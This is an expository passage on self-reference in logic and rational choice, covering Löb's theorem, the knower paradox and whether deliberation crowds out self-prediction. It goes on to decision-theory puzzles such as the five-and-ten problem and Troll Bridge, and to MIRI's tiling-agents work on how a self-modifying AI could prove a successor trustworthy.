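A can, however, prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Taking φ to be a contradiction, A can prove that if it proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that a system of modal logic with Löb's formula as an axiom yields all the general principles of this kind that PA can prove about its own provability.

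### What doesn't follow

An agent that can't prove its own soundness may still be sound. If PA is sound, the sentence that expresses its consistency is true, but PA can't prove it. If a consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves that a search will never succeed, the search never succeeds. Otherwise the theory would also prove that the search succeeds, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent theory can still prove that a search will succeed when it won't, which is how A lost its bet.

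Other reasoners may be able to prove what the agent can't. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA by applying induction to an ordering much longer than that of the whole numbers. PA can't prove that this form of induction is valid, but many mathematicians have good reasons to accept it. A theory weaker than PA can't prove PA consistent, because PA can prove everything the weaker theory can, and PA can't prove its own consistency. This seriously undermined Hilbert's hope of proving powerful theories consistent by very elementary methods. A later section discusses stronger theories that prove weaker ones consistent.

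A also does not have to doubt its individual theorems. Once it proves φ, it can also prove "if I can prove φ, then φ". It cannot prove the general principle, but this does not mean it can disprove it. Some theories can disprove the principle for themselves. PA proves that G is equivalent to PA's own consistency, so the theory PA + ¬G proves that PA's axioms lead to 0 = 1. PA + ¬G includes those axioms, so it proves that it can itself derive 0 = 1, although it also proves that 0 ≠ 1. An agent using this theory would reject its own reflection principle and be mistaken about its own proofs, which a sound agent never does.

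Even if A could prove its own consistency, the proof would be weak evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language, including the one that expresses its consistency. Such a proof would not reassure someone who doubted A's axioms. By the second theorem, a theory that meets the three conditions and proves its own consistency is in fact inconsistent. Any good reason to trust A's axioms must therefore come from something other than A's proof of its own consistency.

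### The paradox of the knower

The problem is even worse for knowledge than for formal proof. In 1960, the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague found that it arises when we suppose an agent knows that whatever it knows is true.

In *A paradox regained*, Kaplan and Montague (1960) started from the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces an exam for next week on a day the pupils won't know in advance. The pupils argue that it can't be on Friday, because they would know by Thursday night, and then rule out the other days in the same way. But the teacher gives the exam on Wednesday, and they are surprised. Kaplan and Montague reduced the puzzle to a form that Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, calls purified, and they named it the paradox of the knower.

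In a simplified version, let Kφ mean that A knows φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence κ equivalent to ¬Kκ. We make three assumptions.

- If A knows κ, then κ is true.
- A knows the previous assumption.
- A knows whatever follows by logic and arithmetic from what it knows.

Let κ be the sentence "A doesn't know κ". Suppose A knows κ. Then κ is true, so A doesn't know κ, which is a contradiction. Therefore A doesn't know κ, and κ is true. This argument used only logic, arithmetic and the assumption that κ is true if A knows it. A knows that assumption, so it also knows the conclusion, κ, which contradicts the proof that A doesn't know κ.

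Gödel's G doesn't cause this contradiction, because T can't prove that if G is provable, then G is true. The corresponding assumption about knowledge, that whatever is known is true, is hard to give up, since we wouldn't ordinarily count a false belief as knowledge. Grim also takes the knower paradox as an argument against omniscience, because κ would still be a problem for a being that knew every truth.

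Montague published a more general result in 1963. As *A Paradox Remains* (Petzolt, 2008) states it, a theory is inconsistent if it contains Robinson arithmetic and has a predicate α such that the theory proves α(φ) → φ for every sentence φ, and proves α(φ) whenever it proves φ. The second condition is called necessitation because Montague was mainly interested in "it is necessary that φ". To prove the theorem, take a sentence μ that the theory proves equivalent to ¬α(μ). The theory proves α(μ) → μ, so it proves ¬α(μ), and hence μ. By necessitation, it also proves α(μ), which contradicts ¬α(μ).

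*Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* presents both results as generalisations of Tarski's theorem. A truth predicate would have both of Montague's properties, because the theory would prove that φ is true if and only if φ. For provability, D1 is the same rule as necessitation, so Montague's theorem gives a quick proof that a consistent T can't prove its whole reflection principle. This proof doesn't use D2 or D3. Löb's theorem needs both, but it shows exactly which parts of the principle T can prove.

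### Which premise to give up

Montague used his theorem against treating necessity as a predicate of sentences. A predicate applies to the name or code of a sentence, whereas an operator, such as "not", attaches directly to the sentence. One reply is to treat "A knows that" as an operator rather than a predicate. The diagonal lemma then has no formula to apply to, so we can't use it to construct κ. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, describes this reply as the current wisdom but argues that switching to operators isn't enough to escape the paradox. The switch also wouldn't help much with a computer program that stores what it knows as a list of sentences, because "the sentence with this code is on the list" is a predicate however we write it.

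C. Anthony Anderson proposed in 1983 that knowledge comes in levels. The sentence κ then concerns only knowledge at the lowest level. An agent that works through the argument comes to know κ at the next level up, so there is no contradiction. The drawback is that no single notion of knowledge covers everything an agent knows.

Necessitation is another candidate for rejection. Dean (2014), in *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic*, breaks the rule down into several principles about reasoning with proofs, using a system that can express both "there is a proof of φ" and "this particular object is a proof of φ". He argues that we should reject the unrestricted rule because one of these principles is intuitively invalid.

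Stephen Maitzen argued in 1998 for giving up closure, the assumption that an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows. People do seem to lack closure, since they often overlook consequences of what they know. But in 2001 Charles Cross gave a version of the paradox that doesn't need closure, because it concerns what anyone could derive from the agent's knowledge rather than what the agent knows. More radical replies change the logic. Some philosophers reject the step from "if A knows κ, then A doesn't know κ" to "A doesn't know κ". Others accept the whole argument and conclude that A both knows κ and doesn't know it.

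For an agent like A, whose "knowledge" consists of what it can prove, the most natural choice is to give up the claim that A can prove its knowledge to be true. Everything A proves may still be true. This is a strange way to talk about human knowledge, but it describes PA if PA is sound.

### Smullyan's reasoners

People can believe things that are false, so belief doesn't satisfy the assumption that caused the problem for knowledge. But someone may believe that her own beliefs are true, and Löb's argument applies to her if her beliefs satisfy the derivability conditions. These conditions don't require □ to mean provability. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out in an exercise that even "x is the code of a sentence" satisfies them.

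In his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987), Raymond Smullyan explains these results through reasoners who visit an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. One type of reasoner believes every logical truth and draws every logical conclusion from his beliefs. Whenever he believes something, he believes that he believes it. He also knows all this about himself. These properties correspond to D1, D2 and D3.

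Suppose a native tells this reasoner, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." The native is a knight if and only if the reasoner never believes it, which is the kind of equivalence the diagonal lemma provides. If the reasoner also believes that he is consistent, he can argue: "If I ever believe he's a knight, I'll believe what he said, which is that I don't believe it. I'll also believe that I do believe it, so I'll be inconsistent. But I'm consistent, so I'll never believe he's a knight. That's what he said, so he is a knight." The reasoner's belief in his own consistency has now made him inconsistent, because he believes that the native is a knight and therefore believes both that he believes it and that he doesn't. Without that belief in his consistency, he would have concluded only that the native is a knight if he himself is consistent.

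Löb's theorem also has a version on the island. Suppose a teacher has convinced the reasoner that if he believes he will pass tomorrow's exam, he will pass. A native then tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, you will pass." The native is a knight if and only if this remark is true, so "the native is a knight" corresponds to ψ and "I will pass" to φ. By following the eleven lines of the proof, the reasoner comes to believe that he will pass. If the teacher was right, this belief is self-fulfilling, like some of the forecasts in the previous section, but if not, he may fail.

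Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if the reasoner believes "if I believe φ, then φ" only when already believing φ. Real people needn't be modest in this sense, because they don't draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. For example, a student can accept that believing she will pass an exam would make her pass, and still not believe she will pass.

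## Predicting a choice while still making it

A woman who has walked home on 990 of the last 1,000 evenings is deciding whether to walk or take the bus tonight. Her friend thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that she will walk. Some philosophers hold that she herself can't sensibly assign any probability to walking until she has decided. Isaac Levi, one of them, summarized the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

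In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz separates two versions of the claim. On the weak thesis, someone making a choice doesn't give any of the options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, she doesn't give them probabilities at all. Most defenders apply both theses only to the choice she is making now. Levi allows her to estimate what she will do tomorrow, just as she would estimate what somebody else will do.

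### Bets on one's own actions

Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis in 1977 by treating probabilities as betting rates. If someone would take either side of a bet that costs 45 dollars and pays 100 if it rains, her probability for rain is 0.45.

Suppose the woman would rather take the bus tonight, and the difference is worth 4 dollars to her. Someone offers her a bet that costs 10 dollars and pays 15 if she walks. If she takes it and walks, she gains 5 dollars, which is more than the 4 dollars by which she prefers the bus, so she should accept. If the bet costs 4 dollars and pays 6, the ratio of price to prize is still two thirds, but she gains only 2 dollars by walking, so she should refuse. Her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, not the odds. She therefore has no betting rate for walking, and if probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability for it either.

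As Rabinowicz reconstructs it, this argument assumes she is certain that she will walk if she takes the bet. But betting on an action isn't the same as deciding to do it. She could be certain if she knew that she always chose rationally, but then she could usually work out what she would choose, which the weak thesis rules out.

He also considers a version without that assumption. Offering her a bet makes her more likely to walk, so her response can't measure how likely she was to walk before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts this but concludes only that probabilities aren't always betting rates. He describes an arrangement that wouldn't affect her choice. She agrees to either buy or sell the bet at a stated price, and the other party decides which. If her probability for walking is 0.9 and the prize is 100 dollars, she should agree only at a price of 90. At 80 she might have to sell a bet that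 is worth 90 to her, and at 95 she might have to buy it. This works only if she has no idea which side she will get and judges each offer by its worst expected result. Rabinowicz admits that these conditions are very rare.

Levi's argument uses bets differently. Suppose the woman now prefers to walk, and someone offers her a bet that pays 100 dollars if she does. She can walk or take the bus, with or without the bet. As long as the bet costs no more than 100 dollars, walking with the bet is at least as good as any other option. Her betting rate for walking is therefore 1, so if probabilities are betting rates, she is certain that she will walk. Levi also holds that an option she is certain to reject is no longer open to her, so she can't choose the bus. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so only the best options are ever open, and a theory of rational choice never rules out an open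 option. Levi avoids this result by denying that the woman has probabilities for her options.

Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to do two things together but not one of them alone. A driver behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he is unsure whether he will change lanes. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) answers that the woman controls both the walk and the bet, so she has no such doubt. If she does, then in his view she isn't deliberating about whether to walk.

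But Levi makes clear that his conclusion holds only if probabilities are betting rates and the rules of rational choice must sometimes exclude an available option. He allows that a deliberating agent could have probabilities for her options without contradicting herself, though he thinks these probabilities would be "a useless epiphenomenon".

### Whether the probabilities have a use

Spohn had also argued that these probabilities are useless, since people choose the option they like most, however probable it is. Rabinowicz replies that even if they were useless, the woman would have no reason to give them up. She may have had good evidence this morning that she would walk, and starting to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence. He also thinks they can be useful, because she needn't spend much time considering an unattractive option she is unlikely to choose.

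These limits can also explain why some people can't make up their minds. In the story Death in Damascus, a man will die if he goes to the city where Death expects to find him, and Death is good at predicting where people will go. The more the man leans towards Damascus, the more likely it seems that Death is waiting there. He then starts to lean towards Aleppo, which makes Aleppo seem dangerous too.

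*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) discusses the work of the philosopher James Joyce in detail. Joyce agrees with Spohn that "I'll probably do this, so I should" is a bad argument, but he points out that the usual formulas for the expected value of an action don't use the probability of that action. An agent can therefore assign probabilities to its own actions without treating them as reasons. Joyce thinks the trouble with bets shows that these probabilities are hard to measure, not that they are incoherent.

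Joyce also gives beliefs about one's own decisions a part in deliberation. Like Velleman, he regards them as self-fulfilling. As walking starts to look better, the woman becomes more confident that she will decide to walk, and when she is certain, she has decided. Until then, she may ignore her 990 walks. Liu and Price think this leaves Joyce and Levi little to disagree about, because others would call Joyce's belief about a decision an intention.

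Joyce's claim that such reasoning is always fallacious may be too strong. In her post *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Amanda Askell imagines a man called Bob who enjoys acting against predictions, including his own. Expecting to walk gives him a reason to take the bus.

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects even the weaker claim that a deliberating agent can't rationally have probabilities for what it will choose. Probability, he says, is our best theory of uncertainty, and people are uncertain about what they will choose. Lacking these probabilities would also mean lacking others. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he has none for her worrying. He also finds it odd that onlookers could estimate his choice when he can't, since he usually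 has better evidence than they do.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. Reporting her confidence as 75 per cent would be misleading, and she hasn't yet arrived at a new figure.

They also argue that the onlooker asks a different question from the one the chooser asks. When the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast, the guest answers by deciding. If the owner then asks whether he expects to order toast today, the guest can only decide again, though an onlooker could answer from the guest's past breakfasts. They admit that a phone in the guest's pocket could calculate the probability while he was making up his mind. Whether the guest then has a probability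 for ordering toast depends on whether the phone counts as part of him.

A programmer can let a program predict its choice while still making it. One part can store an estimate of what the program will do while another part decides, and the deciding part need not use the estimate. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes the dispute to be about what evidence a deliberating person may rationally use, and argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view he attacks. On that reading, how the agent uses the estimate matters more than whether the estimate exists.

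### Five dollars or ten

Self-knowledge can do more harm to an agent that chooses by proof. Frank Ramsey noted in 1929 that "if I do p, q will result" can be read as "either I don't do p, or q will result". He added that one decides whether to do p rather than discovering it. An agent can therefore make the whole statement true by not doing p.

The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. In Demski and Garrabrant's version (*Embedded Agency*, 2019), an agent that cares only about money can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. It has its own source code and a description of its surroundings, in which it gets whichever bill it takes. It looks for a proof that taking the 5 leads to one amount and taking the 10 leads to a smaller amount. It takes the 5 if it finds such a proof, and the 10 if the search ends without one.

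This may be unsafe even though taking the 5 is plainly worse. Let S be the sentence "If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0", and let T be the theory in which the agent reasons.

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of S. It then takes the 5 and gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
2. It doesn't take the 10. The second half of S is therefore also true, because an "if … then" statement with a false first part is true in ordinary logic.
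3. So if S has a proof, S is true. T can prove this from the agent's source code, so T proves □S → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves S.
5. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of S and takes the 5.

The first three steps only show what would happen if S had a proof. Step 4 uses Löb's theorem to turn this into an actual proof of S. The agent would have got 10 dollars by taking the 10, but "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is still true because the agent never takes the 10. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof of S spurious. More thought won't correct the agent's mistake, since its choice makes S true.

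*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". This reduction is correct because the agent gets whatever it takes, so "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is equivalent to "it doesn't take the $10". So "the agent takes the $5" is a version of Henkin's sentence from the previous section, which is true if and only if it has a proof.

The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses a sentence's having a proof in T with the agent's finding one in a particular search. The difference matters because Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, while the agent must stop searching at some point to ever take the 10. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources. That version can apply here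 because the proof in the first three steps uses the agent's code without running its search, so the proof gets only slightly longer as the search limit increases.

We could instead have the agent search for any proofs of what its actions lead to, shortest first, and take the better option. In this simple case, it quickly proves that taking the 10 yields 10, so it does. *Embedded Agency* warns that this result depends on the search order. If the environment behaves the same way but is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer and the agent may find a spurious one first.

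Probabilities don't necessarily solve the problem either. If the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, it can't calculate its expected gain given that it does, because the standard formula divides by the probability that it will, which is zero. A little uncertainty makes the formula usable but doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because it would then be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left.

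*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same fault in agents that get their probabilities for mathematical sentences from a market of simple betting programs. One of these programs can bet all its money that the option the agent avoids would turn out badly. Because the agent keeps avoiding that option, the bet is called off and the program can repeat it in the next round. Both works discuss a partial remedy called epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally tries each action at random and so can learn what happens.

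### Taking any action one proves one won't take

Another repair keeps the proofs and adds a rule that if the agent proves it won't take some action, it takes that action at once.

Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take the 5 or that it won't take the 10. It looks for proofs of what each option leads to only if it finds neither, and then it takes the option with the better result. The first search covers slightly longer proofs than the second.

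If the agent found a proof in T that it wouldn't take the 10, it would take the 10. That run of the program is finite, so T would also prove that the agent takes the 10, making T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the agent never finds a proof that it will avoid an option.

This rule also blocks the spurious proof. The agent gets whatever it takes, so a few extra lines turn a proof of S into a proof that the agent won't take the 10. The first search would find this longer proof, and the agent would take the 10 and get 10 dollars, which makes S false. The argument that S is true if it has a proof therefore fails at its first step, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove S. The second search finds the short, legitimate proof that taking the 5 yields 5 dollars and taking the 10 yields 10, and the agent takes the 10.

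But the agent can't find a proof of its own choice beforehand. If it proved early in its first search that it would take the 10, it could soon prove that it wouldn't take the 5, and the rule would then make it take the 5. Someone who assumes T is consistent can easily prove that the agent takes the 10. T can also prove this by a step-by-step trace of the agent's entire run, but that proof is too long for the agent to find before it acts.

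The rule applies the idea behind Levi's weak thesis to proofs instead of beliefs, so the agent never becomes certain that it will reject an option it is still considering. The rule doesn't need the strong thesis. The agent can conclude from its records that there is a 99 per cent probability that it will take the 10, as long as it doesn't treat this as a proof.

The rule requires the agent to take any action it proves it won't take, however bad the action is. If it proved that it would never jump off a cliff, it would jump. It could find such a proof only if it were inconsistent.

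### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a case where the rule doesn't help. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) can cross a bridge or stay where it is. It gets 10 for crossing safely and 0 for staying. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

Suppose that the agent can tell whether any given sentence has a proof in PA. (No program can do this, but it makes the argument simpler.) With the repair added, the agent applies the first of these rules that fits:

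- If PA proves that it won't cross, it crosses.
- If PA proves that it will cross, it stays.
- If PA proves that crossing leads to +10, it crosses.
- Otherwise, it stays.

Let X be the sentence "If the agent crosses, it gets −10". The proof below adapts Demski's to these rules, and PA can carry out all the reasoning in its first four steps.

1. Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent crosses.
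2. If it crosses because PA proves that crossing leads to +10, then PA proves that crossing leads to both +10 and −10, and so proves that the agent won't cross. The only other reason it could have for crossing is that PA proves it won't.
3. So PA proves that the agent won't cross. By its first rule, the agent crosses if there is such a proof. PA can check that there is one, so it also proves that the agent will cross.
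4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So if PA proves X, X is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Since PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing leads to +10, because the agent would then have a proof that it won't cross. So the agent stays and misses the 10 it would have got by crossing.

In the five-and-ten problem, a few extra lines turned the spurious proof into a proof that the agent would avoid the better option. That isn't possible here, because PA proves only that if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent. To conclude that the agent won't cross, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. An agent whose theory was PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent could prove this bridge safe and would cross it. But a troll that checked the consistency of the stronger theory would stop that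 agent in the same way.

The agent isn't obviously making a mistake by refusing to cross. It would cross only if it could prove that crossing was safe, and it could prove that only if its reasoning were inconsistent, so crossing would be good evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. Someone who seriously doubted her own reasoning might well stay off the bridge too.

But crossing can't make PA inconsistent, and the agent reasons as if it could. The reasoning is also circular, much like that of the agent that always goes left. Crossing would be a sign of inconsistency only because a consistent agent never crosses, and this agent never crosses because it regards crossing as a sign of inconsistency. This objection seems right to me about the choice, because an agent should work out what an action would lead to before it decides that only a faulty agent would take it.

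Using Löb's theorem raises the same difficulty here as in the five-and-ten problem, because a real agent can search only finitely many proofs. The argument would need a bounded version of the theorem, like Critch's, and a check that the steps leading up to it are short enough for the agent's search. The case is also unusual because the troll's behaviour depends on whether the agent's own theory is consistent, and it is hard to think of a chess position where the outcome would depend on that.

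*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes spurious proofs to the meaning of "if" in logic, where "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true whenever I don't take the 10. Someone choosing wants to know what would happen if she did take it. When an agent's code already determines that it will take the 5, answering that question means reasoning about something logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of their own surroundings needs an account of such suppositions, and they discuss two attempts, one based on proof search and the other on causal graphs.

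Writing about a related decision theory, Schwarz asks why the agent must suppose something impossible. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes the 10, which is possible because such agents can exist. But an agent that knows its own source code also knows which kind it is, and would have to set that knowledge aside while choosing.

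## Certifying a successor or a changed version of oneself

An agent that can rewrite its own code, or write another program to take over its work, has to choose a successor as it chooses anything else. In a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this choice for agents that act only on proofs. They were looking for agents that "tile", meaning that each one approves building another very like it, with the same goal, and the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft, the most straightforward design runs into a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle.

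### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent manages a reservoir above a town, and its goal is that the town stays dry. It takes an action only if T, the theory it reasons in, proves that the action meets this goal. It is deciding whether to hand over to a successor, S, which also reasons in T. Each morning S will read the water level and search for a proof that opening a valve at that level would leave the town dry. If S finds a proof, it will open the valve. Until then the valve stays shut, which is always safe.

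Take a single morning, and let O be "S opens the valve" and D be "the town stays dry".

1. If S leaves the valve shut, the town stays dry.
2. If S opens the valve, it has found a proof in T of O → D. The agent can prove this much by reading S's code.
3. To conclude that the town stays dry in this case too, the agent needs □(O → D) → (O → D), or "if T proves that opening the valve is safe, then it is safe".
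4. By Löb's theorem, T proves the sentence in step 3 only if it already proves O → D.

So the agent can't approve S by relying on S's proofs in general. It needs a proof in T that opening the valve is safe at this particular level.

If T is consistent, S will leave the valve shut on a morning when the water is dangerously high, but T can't prove that it will. Suppose T did prove it. T would then also prove "If S opens the valve, the town stays dry", because the first part would be provably false. S would find that proof and open the valve. T would also prove that S opens the valve, which contradicts the first proof. The agent therefore can't approve S if T is consistent, because T never proves that S leaves the valve shut.

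It is natural to suggest that every change to the agent should come with a proof that the change is safe. But the agent already follows that rule. Some safe changes have no proof, which is a nuisance, but the obstacle is more specific: the agent can't find a proof for a successor that will go on applying the same rule. (S searches here without any limit on length. A fixed limit alters the argument, as the next section explains.)

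### Trusting decisions one can't predict

If the agent worked out beforehand what S would do at every water level, it would already have done all of S's work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that a writer can't predict what characters much cleverer than himself would do.

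Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess program could play as well as it does, but its programmers can have good reasons to expect it to win, based on how it chooses its moves. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares looked for a comparable account of how an agent could come to trust a cleverer version of itself. They used formal logic as a simple model of very reliable reasoning, without suggesting that real agents would reason entirely by proof.

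Some of this work moved into higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language that proof-checking software uses. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published reviews of MIRI's research. One reviewer found that the HOL project had formalised a proof system but apparently had no working checker for proofs inside it. A program that updates itself based on such proofs would need a checker. The reviewer classed the project as "high-risk-high-reward".

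### A supply of trust that runs out

An agent can approve its successor if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀ (if T₀ proves φ, then φ). Let T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and so on. At step 3 of the argument above, an agent that uses T₁ can appeal to one of its axioms to trust a successor that uses T₀. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the two theories are different.

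But an agent that starts with T₃ can hand over to one with T₂, which can hand over to one with T₁ and then T₀, and the process stops there. Each successor can also prove less than the agent before it. T₁ proves that PA is consistent but T₀ doesn't, so the last agent would turn down a bet on PA's consistency that its predecessor would have accepted.

Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows a longer chain of successors, but the chain still ends. A theory that contains every Tₙ can approve a successor that uses any one of them, but the agent has to pick one, and that choice limits how many successors can follow. Logicians can continue the sequence with ordinals, which extend counting past the whole numbers. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, however, so the chain of approved successors still ends.

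### Trust that doesn't run out

One repair in the 2013 draft makes each agent's trust in the next depend on a condition it can check. Number the agents 0, 1, 2 and so on. Agent n uses PA plus axioms stating that if no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then whatever agent n + 1 proves is true. The check is finite for any given n, and it always succeeds if set theory is consistent. Every agent can therefore approve the next one in an endless sequence.

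The drawback is that every agent in this sequence proves that set theory is inconsistent, by an argument that uses Löb's theorem. Roughly, each agent concludes that the trust must fail somewhere, and under these axioms it can fail only when a contradiction is found. If set theory is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the agents are all wrong, though none of them will ever derive a contradiction from the mistake.

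Agents that rely on proofs about their successors can fail to achieve their goal. Suppose the goal is that some agent eventually presses a button. Each agent can prove that handing over to a successor is good enough, because the successor will act only if it has proved that somebody will press the button. The successor reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses it. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

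Fallenstein suggested another repair, called parametric polymorphism after a feature of programming languages. All the agents use the same theory, which has an extra symbol κ that stands for some unspecified whole number. For every formula φ, the theory has this axiom:

If κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

At the reservoir, each agent now has to prove that the town will stay dry for the next κ days. Suppose S takes over tomorrow. S acts only if the theory proves that the town will stay dry for κ days from tomorrow. From this, the axiom lets today's agent conclude that the town will stay dry for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If today's agent can also prove that the town will stay dry today, it has proved the full κ days. Tomorrow S can use the same argument about its own successor, in the same theory.

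Löb's theorem does no harm because the theory can't prove that κ is greater than 0. Its axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. The new axioms are vacuously true when κ is 0, and if they hold for one value of κ, they hold for the next. Reasoning from outside the theory, we can therefore conclude that a proof of safety for κ days covers any number of days. The agents can't draw that conclusion themselves, and they can't even prove that κ days is at least one day.

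The draft extended its methods to agents with partial knowledge of a deterministic world, but its extension to probabilities was "very crude", according to its abstract. New information can lower a probability from 99 per cent to 20, but it does not invalidate a proof. An agent that hands over control because its successor will probably do well must therefore allow for the successor changing its mind.

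The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed a different solution, also in 2013. He added to PA the predicate "assertible", for sentences that a reasoner has good grounds to assert. His systems can prove that all their own theorems are assertible, which Weaver regarded as a way for them to verify their own soundness. They have no general rule for inferring φ from "φ is assertible", so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The agent at the reservoir would hand over to S if it proved that "the town will stay dry" is assertible.

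But a consistent system of this kind can't prove that "0 = 1" isn't assertible. If it could, it would prove that "0 = 1" isn't one of its theorems, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The system therefore can't rule out that every sentence is assertible. Anyone who builds an agent to act on assertibility needs a reason from outside the system to think that assertible sentences are generally true.

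### Trust between agents that maximise expected value

Abram Demski, a longtime researcher on tiling, has given up the approach based on Löb's theorem. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) he writes that results about probabilistic agents seem strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions", and that expected value is a better way to think about agents. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than have the system prove that each of its actions is safe.

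Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't want to modify the other even if it could. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In their main example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for 10 dollars, and on tails it pays the agent 100 dollars if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, planning to pay gains the agent 45 dollars on average. An ordinary agent refuses once it has seen heads, because paying would then only lose it money. Before the toss, it therefore has a reason to turn itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent has no such reason, because it already pays after seeing heads.

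If the agent chooses a complete plan in one calculation, the proof that it tiles is short. The proof assumes that how well a plan does depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, contrary to the Vingean principle, so no part of the agent has to trust any other.

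They then consider an agent that works out its response to each situation separately. These choices can conflict with the choice it would make for all situations together. Suppose it has to press a green or a red button on two occasions that it can tell apart, and gets 10 dollars for green both times, 5 dollars for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance of green on the other occasion is below one third, it expects more money from red, but it would prefer to modify itself to press green both times. The theorem for this kind of agent assumes that no such conflicts arise, that a modification changes only one response, and that the agent knows the rule by which it will decide but not necessarily what it will decide. Under these conditions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

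The proof also relies heavily on the assumption that the agent expects its future choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it could pick out now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that the assumption comes close to breaking the Vingean principle again. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up, lets the agent's estimate be too low by some amount and finds that the error does not grow in the proof. If the agent undervalues its future choice by up to 2 dollars, a self-modification can look better by at most 2 dollars. To trust itself fully, the agent would have to reduce this error to zero as it learned, for all the modifications open to it at once.

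Some work on proofs continues. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), by James Payor, starts with a program that accepts only provably safe successors and can't prove itself safe, then changes the program slightly so that it can trust itself. Demski hopes to use Payor's lemma in place of Löb's theorem when agents reason about cooperation. The lemma is that if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ. Since φ → (□φ → φ) is a truth of logic, T proves □φ → □(□φ → φ). Combined with the assumption, this gives □φ → φ. T therefore proves □(□φ → φ), and the assumption then gives φ. Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one needs no sentence that refers to itself.

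### How much the obstacle matters

The case for near-certain guarantees is that small risks add up over many changes. If an agent changes itself 1,000 times, and each change has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of ruining its goals, the goals have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving all the changes. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over a billion changes, the risk from each would have to be about one in 100 billion. Establishing that by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. When he announced the draft, Yudkowsky argued that extra steps in a proof add no further risk, because everything that follows from true axioms is true. He therefore thought something like proof might suit early changes to an AI's code, inside the fairly predictable environment of a computer chip.

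The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the same method produces all 1,000 changes, they are likely to succeed or fail together, and evidence that the method works is evidence about every change. If the only risk is a shared one of 0.1 per cent, the total risk stays at 0.1 per cent. Proofs also have a shared risk, because a goal written down wrongly at the start will pass every later check.

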